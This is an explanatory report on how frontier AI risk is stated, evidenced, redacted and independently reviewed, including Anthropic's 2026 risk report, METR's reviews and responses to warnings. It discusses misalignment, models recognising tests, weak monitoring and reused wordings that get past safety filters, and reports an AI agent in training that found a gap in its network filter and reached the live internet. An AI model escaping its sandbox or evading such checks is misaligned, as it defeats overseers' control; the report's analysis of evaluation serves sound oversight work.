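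METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In a summary of the original review, METR (2026) explains that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the risk report's evidence. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. A board that saw only the words "very low" could not have known that the report's evidence was inadequate, even if the conclusion was correct.

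The agreement also has limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it made no redactions. METR also endorsed the phrase "very low" without giving a number for the risk. It came closest when it recommended that future surveys offer an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". In US intelligence reports, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Anthropic and METR may have similar probabilities in mind, but Kent's colleagues agreed on a phrase too, and he found that they meant different probabilities by it when he asked them.

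### The case against numbers

The most common objection to numbers is false precision. An expert who gives a rough judgement as "1.3%" implies a calculation that nobody has done. People may also repeat the number without its caveats, so a board may treat a guess from a technical appendix as fact.

Evaluators can give the size of a risk as a range instead of a single figure. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an evaluator who replaces a 40% chance that a model will produce false information with a chance between 25% and 50%. They suggest comparing such figures with familiar events. Here, 25% is the chance of two heads in two coin tosses, and 50% is the chance of one head in one toss. For smaller risks, the chance of seven heads in a row is just under 1%.

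A wide range can still be useful. If a precaution is worthwhile at any chance above 1%, as in the earlier example of the cost-loss rule, a board can act on "between 2% and 15%" without knowing the exact figure. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, the range alone doesn't show whether the precaution is worthwhile, but the board knows that better evidence could change its decision.

Wilson and colleagues also recommend that assessors state how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. Two teams might both estimate a 2% chance, one after trials with hundreds of novices and the other after an afternoon's discussion. If the first estimate is labelled well supported and the second weakly supported, a board can see which is more likely to change. This works only if the teams also give their reasons, since "weak" and "strong" are as open to interpretation as "low" and "high".

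The lack of a base rate is a harder problem. Weather forecasters can count how often it froze on similar nights, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Anthropic acknowledged that the probabilities for automated research were hard to assess and that it had reached no consensus on a specific figure.

This objection applies to words too. Someone who calls a risk "very low" has also made an estimate without a base rate, and one that is harder for others to question. If the testers can't estimate the chance, they can follow Kent's rule and call the event possible, without adding "very low" or "serious". That would be more accurate, though less reassuring to a board.

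A fixed scale is a compromise for organisations that want to keep using words. A developer could define "very low" as, for example, a chance below 1% per year, and print that range every time the phrase appears. It would also need to define the event and the period, because otherwise one reader might think of any serious attack this month and another of a global catastrophe this decade. If several developers shared a scale, regulators could compare their reports. The scale would need several levels below 1%, since a 0.5% yearly chance of a global catastrophe is 1,000 times as large as a 0.0005% chance.

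### Can risk models supply the numbers?

Quantitative risk models divide a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply those chances. Anthropic describes the threat from novel weapons this way. A well-resourced group would have to try to make such a weapon, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

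Suppose experts put the chance of each step, given the ones before it, between 2% and 20%. The chance of all three is then between

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000, and

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 1 in 125.

If the estimate for each of three steps is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The extremes are less likely than the middle if the errors are independent, but experts who are too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all of them.

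In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot study in which experts estimated probabilities from a model's results on hacking challenges. The researchers consider the method promising but in need of improvement.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests showed that a model had already reached it by the time the institute published the results. This was the easiest part of the forecast to check, so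 the error is a reason for caution about the rest.

These methods can't yet produce an estimate of catastrophic risk that a developer could defend to within a factor of ten. They are better at comparing options. If a filter halves the chance that a weapons project succeeds, it halves the overall risk in the three-step example, whether that risk starts at 1 in 125 or 1 in 125,000. This assumes that the group can't switch to an unfiltered model, so the developer also needs to estimate the chance that it could.

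## What must a report contain for its conclusion to be checked?

A risk rating, whether a word or a number, is of little use to readers who can't see how the developer arrived at it. In June 2025 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published test results on which their models often scored well, but usually didn't explain how those results supported the conclusion that the models were not too dangerous. For example, a model might outscore experts on virology questions while its developer concludes that it gives novices little help. Both can be true if novices mainly lack something the questions don't test. In that case the developer has to name what novices lack and show that the model doesn't provide it.

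### What to report about a test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist that includes this missing step in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks (sets of scored questions or tasks) about chemical and biological weapons.

| Part of the checklist | What the developer should report |
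|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The route to harm, any score that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with the model's response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how anyone checked the grading |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the ability |
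| The model's performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| A baseline | How people did on the test and how the testers recruited them, or another comparison with a reason for choosing it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would show it to be wrong, predictions, disagreements, and the time allowed for interpreting results before release |

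Some of the drier items in a report can change how a reader understands a result. On Astra's test of laboratory know-how, for example, a reader who didn't know that the model's trained refusals were active would have read the raw score of 63% as a clear failure.

The items on interpretation are the most demanding. A developer that states in advance which result would overturn its conclusion will find it harder to explain that result away later. The time allowed for interpretation matters because companies often test and write under commercial pressure. A team with two days is less likely to notice a broken tool than a team with a month. Disagreements are also informative, as with the Anthropic staff who initially gave more worrying answers in the February survey.

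STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer can complete the whole checklist for a test that is far too easy.

In a follow-up, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the others lacked, so the companies could have improved their reports by copying one another. All three were weaker on sample test material and full elicitation conditions, which readers need to interpret a low score.

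### Tracing a score, and linking it to a decision

Developers' results are also hard to compare because the same test name can refer to different measurements. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) describes an online tool that combines about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and lets readers trace a score to the exact questions and scoring rule. For instance, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of that test.

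The researchers also used the tool to audit public reporting, and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. The audit covered tests of all kinds, so the figures for dangerous-capability evaluations may be better or worse. The audit's findings still suggest caution about any score that only the developer has published.

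Evaluation Cards have separate views for research and policy readers, and the main benefit of both is that readers can trace a score back to its evidence. A board or regulator also needs to know how the score affected the decision. The simplest way to show this is to state what the developer would have done if the score had been different: "Below 50%, we would have released the model without the biology filter." If no plausible score would have changed the decision, it rests on other evidence, which readers need to see instead.

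### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The writer starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, until evidence can support each one directly. At every level, the writer explains why the evidence is good enough and why the smaller claims add up to the larger one. The writer also looks for counter-evidence that would undermine this reasoning, and either answers it or makes a weaker claim.

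In OpenAI's reasoning about Astra's biology safeguards, for example, the claim would be that the safeguards make it unlikely that a novice gets enough help to build a weapon. The evidence includes SecureBio's test, in which the model failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests it should have refused. The claim therefore depends on OpenAI's argument that someone building a weapon would have to get help repeatedly.

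Suppose the project needs ten answers. If each request has a separate 17.1% chance of getting through, the chance that all ten do is

0.171¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000002, or about 1 in 47 million.

The counter-evidence is that the chances are probably not independent, because someone who finds a wording that gets past the safeguards once can use it again. In the extreme case, where a method that works for one request works for all of them, the chance that every request succeeds is 17.1%. The strength of the case therefore depends much less on the refusal rate than on whether failures are correlated and whether OpenAI would ban the account in time, which a list of scores would not have shown.

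A well-known weakness of the method is that people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case missed the danger because they widely assumed that the aircraft was safe after decades of flying.

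*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI developers' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is also sceptical of asking outsiders to verify safety cases at this stage, because there is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She thinks investigators should form their own hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence, as scientists do. An investigator who only checks the developer's argument may miss a danger that the developer left out.

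### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers models up to 15 July. One of its three subjects is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic divides its argument about this risk into eight main claims, so the argument is structured much like a safety case.

| What Anthropic assesses | Its judgement |
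|---|---|
| Strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment it knows about | Low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally | Very unlikely |
| Harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| Whether safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Whether they would do so for unknown, general misalignment | Somewhat likely |
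| Its analysis of the possible threats | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

This structure lets a reader disagree with a particular point and see how that affects the conclusion. For instance, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe from unknown, general misalignment. The overall conclusion therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being "very unlikely".

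Anthropic supports that judgement with four others, each more cautious. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its alignment assessment alone, the latter being a set of tests of how the current models behave. It considers such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experience with adversarially designed training or its review of how it trained these models alone.

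Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each argument would bring someone who started at 50% down to that figure. If the four are independent, their odds multiply:

(20/80)² × (35/65)² ≈ 0.018, or a chance of about 2%.

If they all depend on one assumption, such as that severe misalignment would have shown up somewhere by now, the chance could remain close to 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken both the alignment assessment and the evidence that models can't do much covertly.

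Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Without numbers, readers can't tell how far the estimate moved.

Most of the press coverage was about the rating, which was arguably not the most important part of the document. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a disclosure in the document's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. A director who read only the summary ratings could easily have missed this eleven-month gap.

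Outsiders knew about the gap because Anthropic chose to report it. In a commentary also called *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His favourable view depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. Readers can't check that from the report, however long it is, so someone else has to look at what the company left out.

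### What METR found

METR reviewed the misalignment chapter in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

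METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the rating for different reasons, and the reasons affect how long it will stay valid. If the risk is low because Anthropic has trained its models well, it may stay low as the models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet cause a catastrophe, each more capable model weakens the conclusion. A board told only that an outside reviewer agreed with "low" won't know that the rating may soon be out of date.

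The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could not have reached that conclusion.

The disagreement in November concerned the threshold in Anthropic's policy for dramatic acceleration of AI research, which Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A company reaches the threshold when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

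According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's internal text was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

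The difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly smaller than the error in the estimate. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 44% chance that the true factor is above 2. Anthropic had reason to put the chance lower because it thought its estimate was probably too high. Even so, a reader of the public sentence would not have guessed that the chances were nearly even.

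METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to come before the danger, while there is time to act. Cotra went further and concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

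### What redaction did to the evidence

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had much deeper access. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

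| METR's work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

METR knew far more in November, but its readers could check less of its reasoning. This is probably hard to avoid, because an evaluator with more access sees more confidential information, which it may have to redact. So neither the amount of access nor the number of redactions is enough by itself to judge a review.

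METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly where the gaps were, but they couldn't judge how METR had weighed the evidence. This was a serious loss because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

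### What to withhold, and from whom

Some details should stay out of a public report. The questions in a good test of weapons knowledge show the steps where novices fail, and a description of how testers got past a filter can teach others to do the same. Anthropic said it redacted text from an earlier 2026 report if the text would make misuse more likely, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It gave technical staff and some outside reviewers access to the redacted text, and asked the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

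The reason Anthropic gave in November is harder to assess, because keeping research methods secret may slow a dangerous race between companies but also protects Anthropic's lead. An outsider can't tell which purpose led to a particular redaction. A developer could help by labelling each redaction with its reason, so that readers could at least see how much of the missing evidence concerned weapons and how much concerned business.

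McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers omit hazardous details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed reporting tiers for biology evaluations, which avoid an all-or-nothing choice about publication. One possible division is this:

| Information | Who could see it |
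|---|---|
| Number of questions, pass mark, treatment of refusals, uncertainty, a harmless sample question | Everyone |
| Full questions and answers, and the weapons steps they concern | Government specialists and biosecurity evaluators |
| Working methods of getting past a safeguard | The developer's engineers, the evaluator, and other developers whose models share the flaw |
| Computing power, training methods and research speed | Evaluators with access to the company, under a duty of confidentiality |

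The top row contains most of what a reader needs to follow an argument about biology. Disclosing a pass mark can't help anyone make a pathogen, so "information hazard" is a poor reason for leaving it out. The bottom row is more difficult because the evidence for or against a claim about research speed may be almost entirely commercial secrets.

Cotra argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Companies could then copy safety methods that work elsewhere, and scientists with no stake in the industry could form their own view. Readers also need to see how the evaluator got from the evidence to its judgement so they can tell whether the investigation was careful or lenient.

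### Can readers trust the evaluator?

The more a company withholds, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement and independence. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six members, that Anthropic gave them company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

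In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR can't do this job. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw. Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

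The financial objections vary in strength. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise be expensive. It also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The money came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the foundation always meant the money for METR, but concedes there is no proof.

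*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Such closeness could bias evaluators towards seeing danger, whereas Gyges fears that friendship will make them lenient. The same organisation could have both biases on different questions.

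METR's published findings are some evidence that it was not lenient with Anthropic. METR called one part of the company's report far from adequate and thought Anthropic might have crossed a threshold it had publicly said it had not reached. But published criticism doesn't show what an evaluator chose not to investigate, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be selective about what it disputes. Review by a second evaluator with the same access but different funders would be a better test. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and either could examine evidence that METR has already interpreted.

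OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

### How much assurance a review gives

"An independent evaluator agreed" can describe anything from an afternoon's reading to months of work inside a company. Accountants avoid this ambiguity by stating a level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that the accounts are fair. For limited assurance, the auditor does much less, mostly asking questions and looking for anomalies, and reports only having found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. This is close to "we found no sign of the ability", the weakest of the rule-out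 claims.

METR's October review, which relied on a single document, could support limited assurance at most. Brundage and colleagues (2026) have proposed four assurance levels for AI audits, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that can withstand deception. Stating the assurance level on the first page would help a director who has no time to read about the evaluator's access.

Auditors also have standard ways to report that they could not confirm part of a company's accounts. They can name that part in a qualified opinion, or decline to give an opinion if the missing evidence is too important. An AI evaluator could do the same, for example by writing, "We agree that the risk is low, except that we could not examine how the company monitors its models during training."

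Until AI evaluation has agreed standards, readers need to see more of the evidence behind an evaluator's opinion than they would expect from a financial auditor, which limits how much a report can redact. Investors accept an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers, but auditors apply detailed accounting standards, need a licence and can be sued if they are careless. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for what counts as an acceptable risk of losing control of a model, so two competent teams could see the same files and disagree.

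## Do officials and executives act on formal warnings?

Most research on warnings concerns people who decide for themselves and their families. A minister, a county manager or a chief executive decides on behalf of others, has expert advisers and can give orders. Researchers know much less about how such people respond to warnings. Much of the evidence comes from disaster inquiries, which seldom examine warnings that officials handled well.

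*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), one of the few large studies of officials themselves, covers more than 60,000 judgements of uncertainty by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and shared biases common among the public, despite strong incentives to be accurate. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. These results give reason to doubt that experience alone stops officials from misreading warnings, though the study did not examine whether they act on them.

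### The alarm of 30 January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alert level under the legally binding International Health Regulations. According to the Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021), WHO's Emergency Committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 but did not declare an emergency. The declaration came eight days later. By then China had counted more than 20,000 known or suspected infections, and 170 people had died.

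The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) found that only a minority of governments then took comprehensive and coordinated measures, and it called February 2020 a "lost month". According to the panel, most governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and "wait and see" seemed less costly than acting while they were unsure how serious the virus was.

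The Conversation's *Too late, already bolted* describes the panel's finding that many governments also did not realise the declaration was the highest alert WHO's director-general could issue. On 11 March WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, which is a more familiar word but not a level of alert under the regulations. A government that waited for that word before acting lost almost six weeks.

If cases in an outbreak double every five days, a government that waits 30 days to act will face 64 times as many cases. Waiting still looks attractive when the drawbacks of acting are certain but the harm it would prevent is not.

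Some governments did act early, a few before they had a confirmed case. The panel notes that the SARS epidemic of 2003 had led the most affected Asian countries to set up clear command structures for future outbreaks. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, acted even faster and began sponsoring vaccine candidates on 20 January, ten days before the declaration, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. These examples suggest that people act sooner when they already have a plan, money and authority. They don't prove it, because countries that had suffered from SARS also had more reason to fear a similar virus.

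### How the worst case reached British ministers

British ministers had an estimate of how far Covid-19 could spread as well as a formal alarm. UK officials plan for emergencies around a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of events. The chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* concludes that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that up to 80% of people could catch the virus in this scenario. All four still failed to respond with enough urgency, partly because they relied on misleading assurances that the UK was properly prepared. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

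Readers given an infection rate of 80% must also work out the consequences themselves. *Johnson listened to his scientists*, a Reuters investigation from April 2020 carried by Eastern Eye, describes a 2 March assessment in which the government's modelling advisers implied more than 500,000 deaths but did not state the total. If 80% of nearly 70 million people catch a virus that kills 1% of them, about 550,000 die. The next day, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told a press conference that the country remained "extremely well prepared".

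Bradley and Roussos, in *Following the Science*, argue that a focus on reasonable worst cases discards information that decision-makers need, such as how likely the scenario is. A 1% chance and a 50% chance of 550,000 deaths have the same worst case, but the expected numbers of deaths are 5,500 and 275,000. In the National Academies' *Communicating Risks of Atypical Tropical Cyclones* (2024), two US forecasters recommend worst cases for exercises that test emergency plans, but warn that in public messages they can distract from more relevant dangers.

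The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* describes how advice also passed through intermediaries before reaching ministers. In Wales, the public health agency normally reached ministers only through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, the first minister at the time, told the inquiry he could not rule out that hearing the agency's view more directly would have changed what his government did. Scotland had a similar arrangement, and a director of its public health agency said people interpreted what they heard, then reinterpreted it to fit what they had been asked.

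Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, set up a Scottish group partly because she was concerned that her ministers could not question members of SAGE, the UK's main scientific advisory group for emergencies. In Northern Ireland, nobody summarised SAGE's papers for ministers until late April. The scientist who eventually organised summaries had been on sick leave for almost six weeks, and no one had done it in his absence. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, meetings covered the virus only under "any other business" until 24 February in Northern Ireland and 25 February in Scotland.

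The inquiry criticises the scientific advice as well as ministers and the route the advice took. It praises SAGE overall, but its report has a section headed "Flawed scientific advice". It also found that the UK government had not clearly stated its objectives, which limited how useful the scientists could be. Advisers can't say which measures are enough unless they know whether the government wants to stop an outbreak or slow it down.

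### Hurricane Ian and a written trigger

US forecasters can warn of a storm surge, but only state and local officials can order people to evacuate. Craig Fugate, a former head of the federal emergency agency, points out this legal distinction in the National Academies' *Risk Communication and Decision Making in Communities* (2024). So when Hurricane Ian approached Florida in September 2022, Lee County officials had to decide whether and when to evacuate their coast.

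They had settled part of that decision in advance. Under the county's emergency plan, a 10% chance of a six-foot storm surge was enough for an evacuation, according to PolitiFact. Fox 4 reports that the plan also set a condition for evacuating Zone A, the most exposed area, which was a 40% chance of a four-foot surge. The table combines PolitiFact's timeline with reporting by CNN (2022) and GBH's *Florida officials face questions over the late evacuation order in Lee County* (2022).

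| Time | Forecast for Lee County | Lee County's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 25 September | Risk of a 4–7 ft surge on the coast | No order |
| Monday 26 September | 10–40% chance of more than 6 ft in many areas | No order, though several other counties issued theirs |
| Tuesday 27 September, about 7 a.m. | 5–10 ft by 8 a.m. | Order for Zone A and parts of Zone B |
| Later on Tuesday | 8–12 ft by 11 a.m. | Order extended to all of Zone B and parts of Zone C |
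| Wednesday 28 September, 3:05 p.m. | Landfall | |

The first evacuation order came about 32 hours before landfall. WGCU (2022) reports that the county's plan called for the most vulnerable coastal residents to leave 48 hours before landfall. By 25 October, officials had linked 57 deaths in the county to the storm.

Cecil Pendergrass, who chaired Lee County's board of commissioners, explained that the county was not in the forecast cone 72 hours before the storm. Central Florida Public Media's *Officials face questions over the late evacuation order in Florida's Lee County* (2022) reports that forecasters expected a deadly surge well beyond the cone. So at least one senior official seems to have taken the cone's edge as the limit of the danger, as some Florida residents had in 2004.

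The county manager, Roger Desjarlais, gave a different reason: "given the uncertainty of the path, the timing just wasn't right" (WUSF, 2022). But a 10% trigger already allows for that uncertainty, because whoever chose it had accepted that most evacuations at that level would prove unnecessary. By waiting for a clearer forecast, the county in effect used a higher trigger that nobody had written down.

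Earlier false alarms had probably made officials more reluctant to act. WGCU describes the county's "Just-in-Time" approach to evacuation as a response to past over-evacuation. Daphne LaDue, a researcher who spoke at the National Academies workshop, similarly found that emergency managers in the southeastern United States had developed an "amiable distrust" of tornado forecasts. They trusted the forecasters' intentions but relied more on their own experience. One community had spent $200,000 preparing for a tornado that never touched down. This is better evidence of a cry-wolf effect among officials than any of the household studies, although it comes from interviews and one county's history.

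In The Christian Science Monitor's *Evacuation orders, safety, and Florida's hurricane culture*, the planning expert John Renne calls the timing of Lee County's evacuation order reasonable, because an earlier evacuation could have clogged the roads for people further north if Ian had continued towards Tampa. The Miami Herald reports that Lee County acted 13 hours after Pinellas and 17 hours after Hillsborough, but also that experts caution against comparing counties with different populations and geography. An earlier order would not have saved everyone, because some residents would have stayed anyway.

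### Why governments accept or reject warnings of war

Documents that predicted a disaster are easy to find afterwards, and they can make it seem that leaders ignored a clear warning. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) tested whether such warnings were really so clear. They studied how the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the security organisation OSCE handled warnings about the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

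Their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, argues that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most analyses of the political situation abroad were not clearly presented as warnings. Others hedged the warning heavily or put it in routine reporting, where a busy minister could miss it.

Several of the factors that Meyer and colleagues found most important were outside the warner's control. Some conflicts were harder to predict than others, governments had more at stake in some countries, and other crises took up leaders' attention. Leaders were also influenced by the policies they already favoured. But the warner's credibility and skill mattered too, whether the warner was a government official or one of a few respected outsiders.

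In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) advised warners to identify the most relevant recipients, build relationships with them and fit the content and timing of warnings to their needs. They added that an organisation that cannot recommend credible actions should concentrate on high-quality reporting, because weak recommendations would damage its credibility. This qualifies the advice from research on households that a warning should always include instructions. A test team that knows how to break into a browser but not how to restrict a product could name someone who knows how to do that, instead of guessing at a remedy.

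These conclusions come from a few conflicts, and it is hard to know afterwards what persuaded someone. But they are more useful to the writer of a warning than the common explanation that leaders lacked political will.

### How AI companies respond to outside findings

The only large study of how AI companies respond to outside evaluations is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings in them and narrowed these down as follows.

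| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about advanced AI models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate company response on record | 154 |

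The researchers found a company response to only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 14%. They counted a response only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly credited the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

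The study measures what companies documented, which may be much less than what they did. If an evaluator reported a way round a filter and the company's engineers fixed it without announcing it, the study would record no response. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be about 57% rather than 14%. A company may have good reasons not to announce a fix, since describing it can reveal the flaw. The figures also depend on the researchers' judgement of which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate.

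The low figure is therefore weak evidence that companies ignore outside findings, though it strongly suggests that outsiders usually can't tell whether they do. Without a public response, evaluators also can't learn which kinds of finding lead to action.

### Decisions after tests and after incidents

A few decisions are better documented because the companies announced them. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software, because the model's hacking ability had jumped. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a later review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. The improvement in exploiting flaws may have been enough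 to justify the restriction, since an attacker who can exploit known flaws faster can do harm before users install the fix.

OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents. In the first, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which attributes it to the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary test evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

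The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. The company stopped the affected run when that assumption failed, and later paused other work on its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. The pause ended on 1 October.

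| Decision | What came before it | What the company held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Evidence of a jump in hacking ability | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Use by selected organisations |
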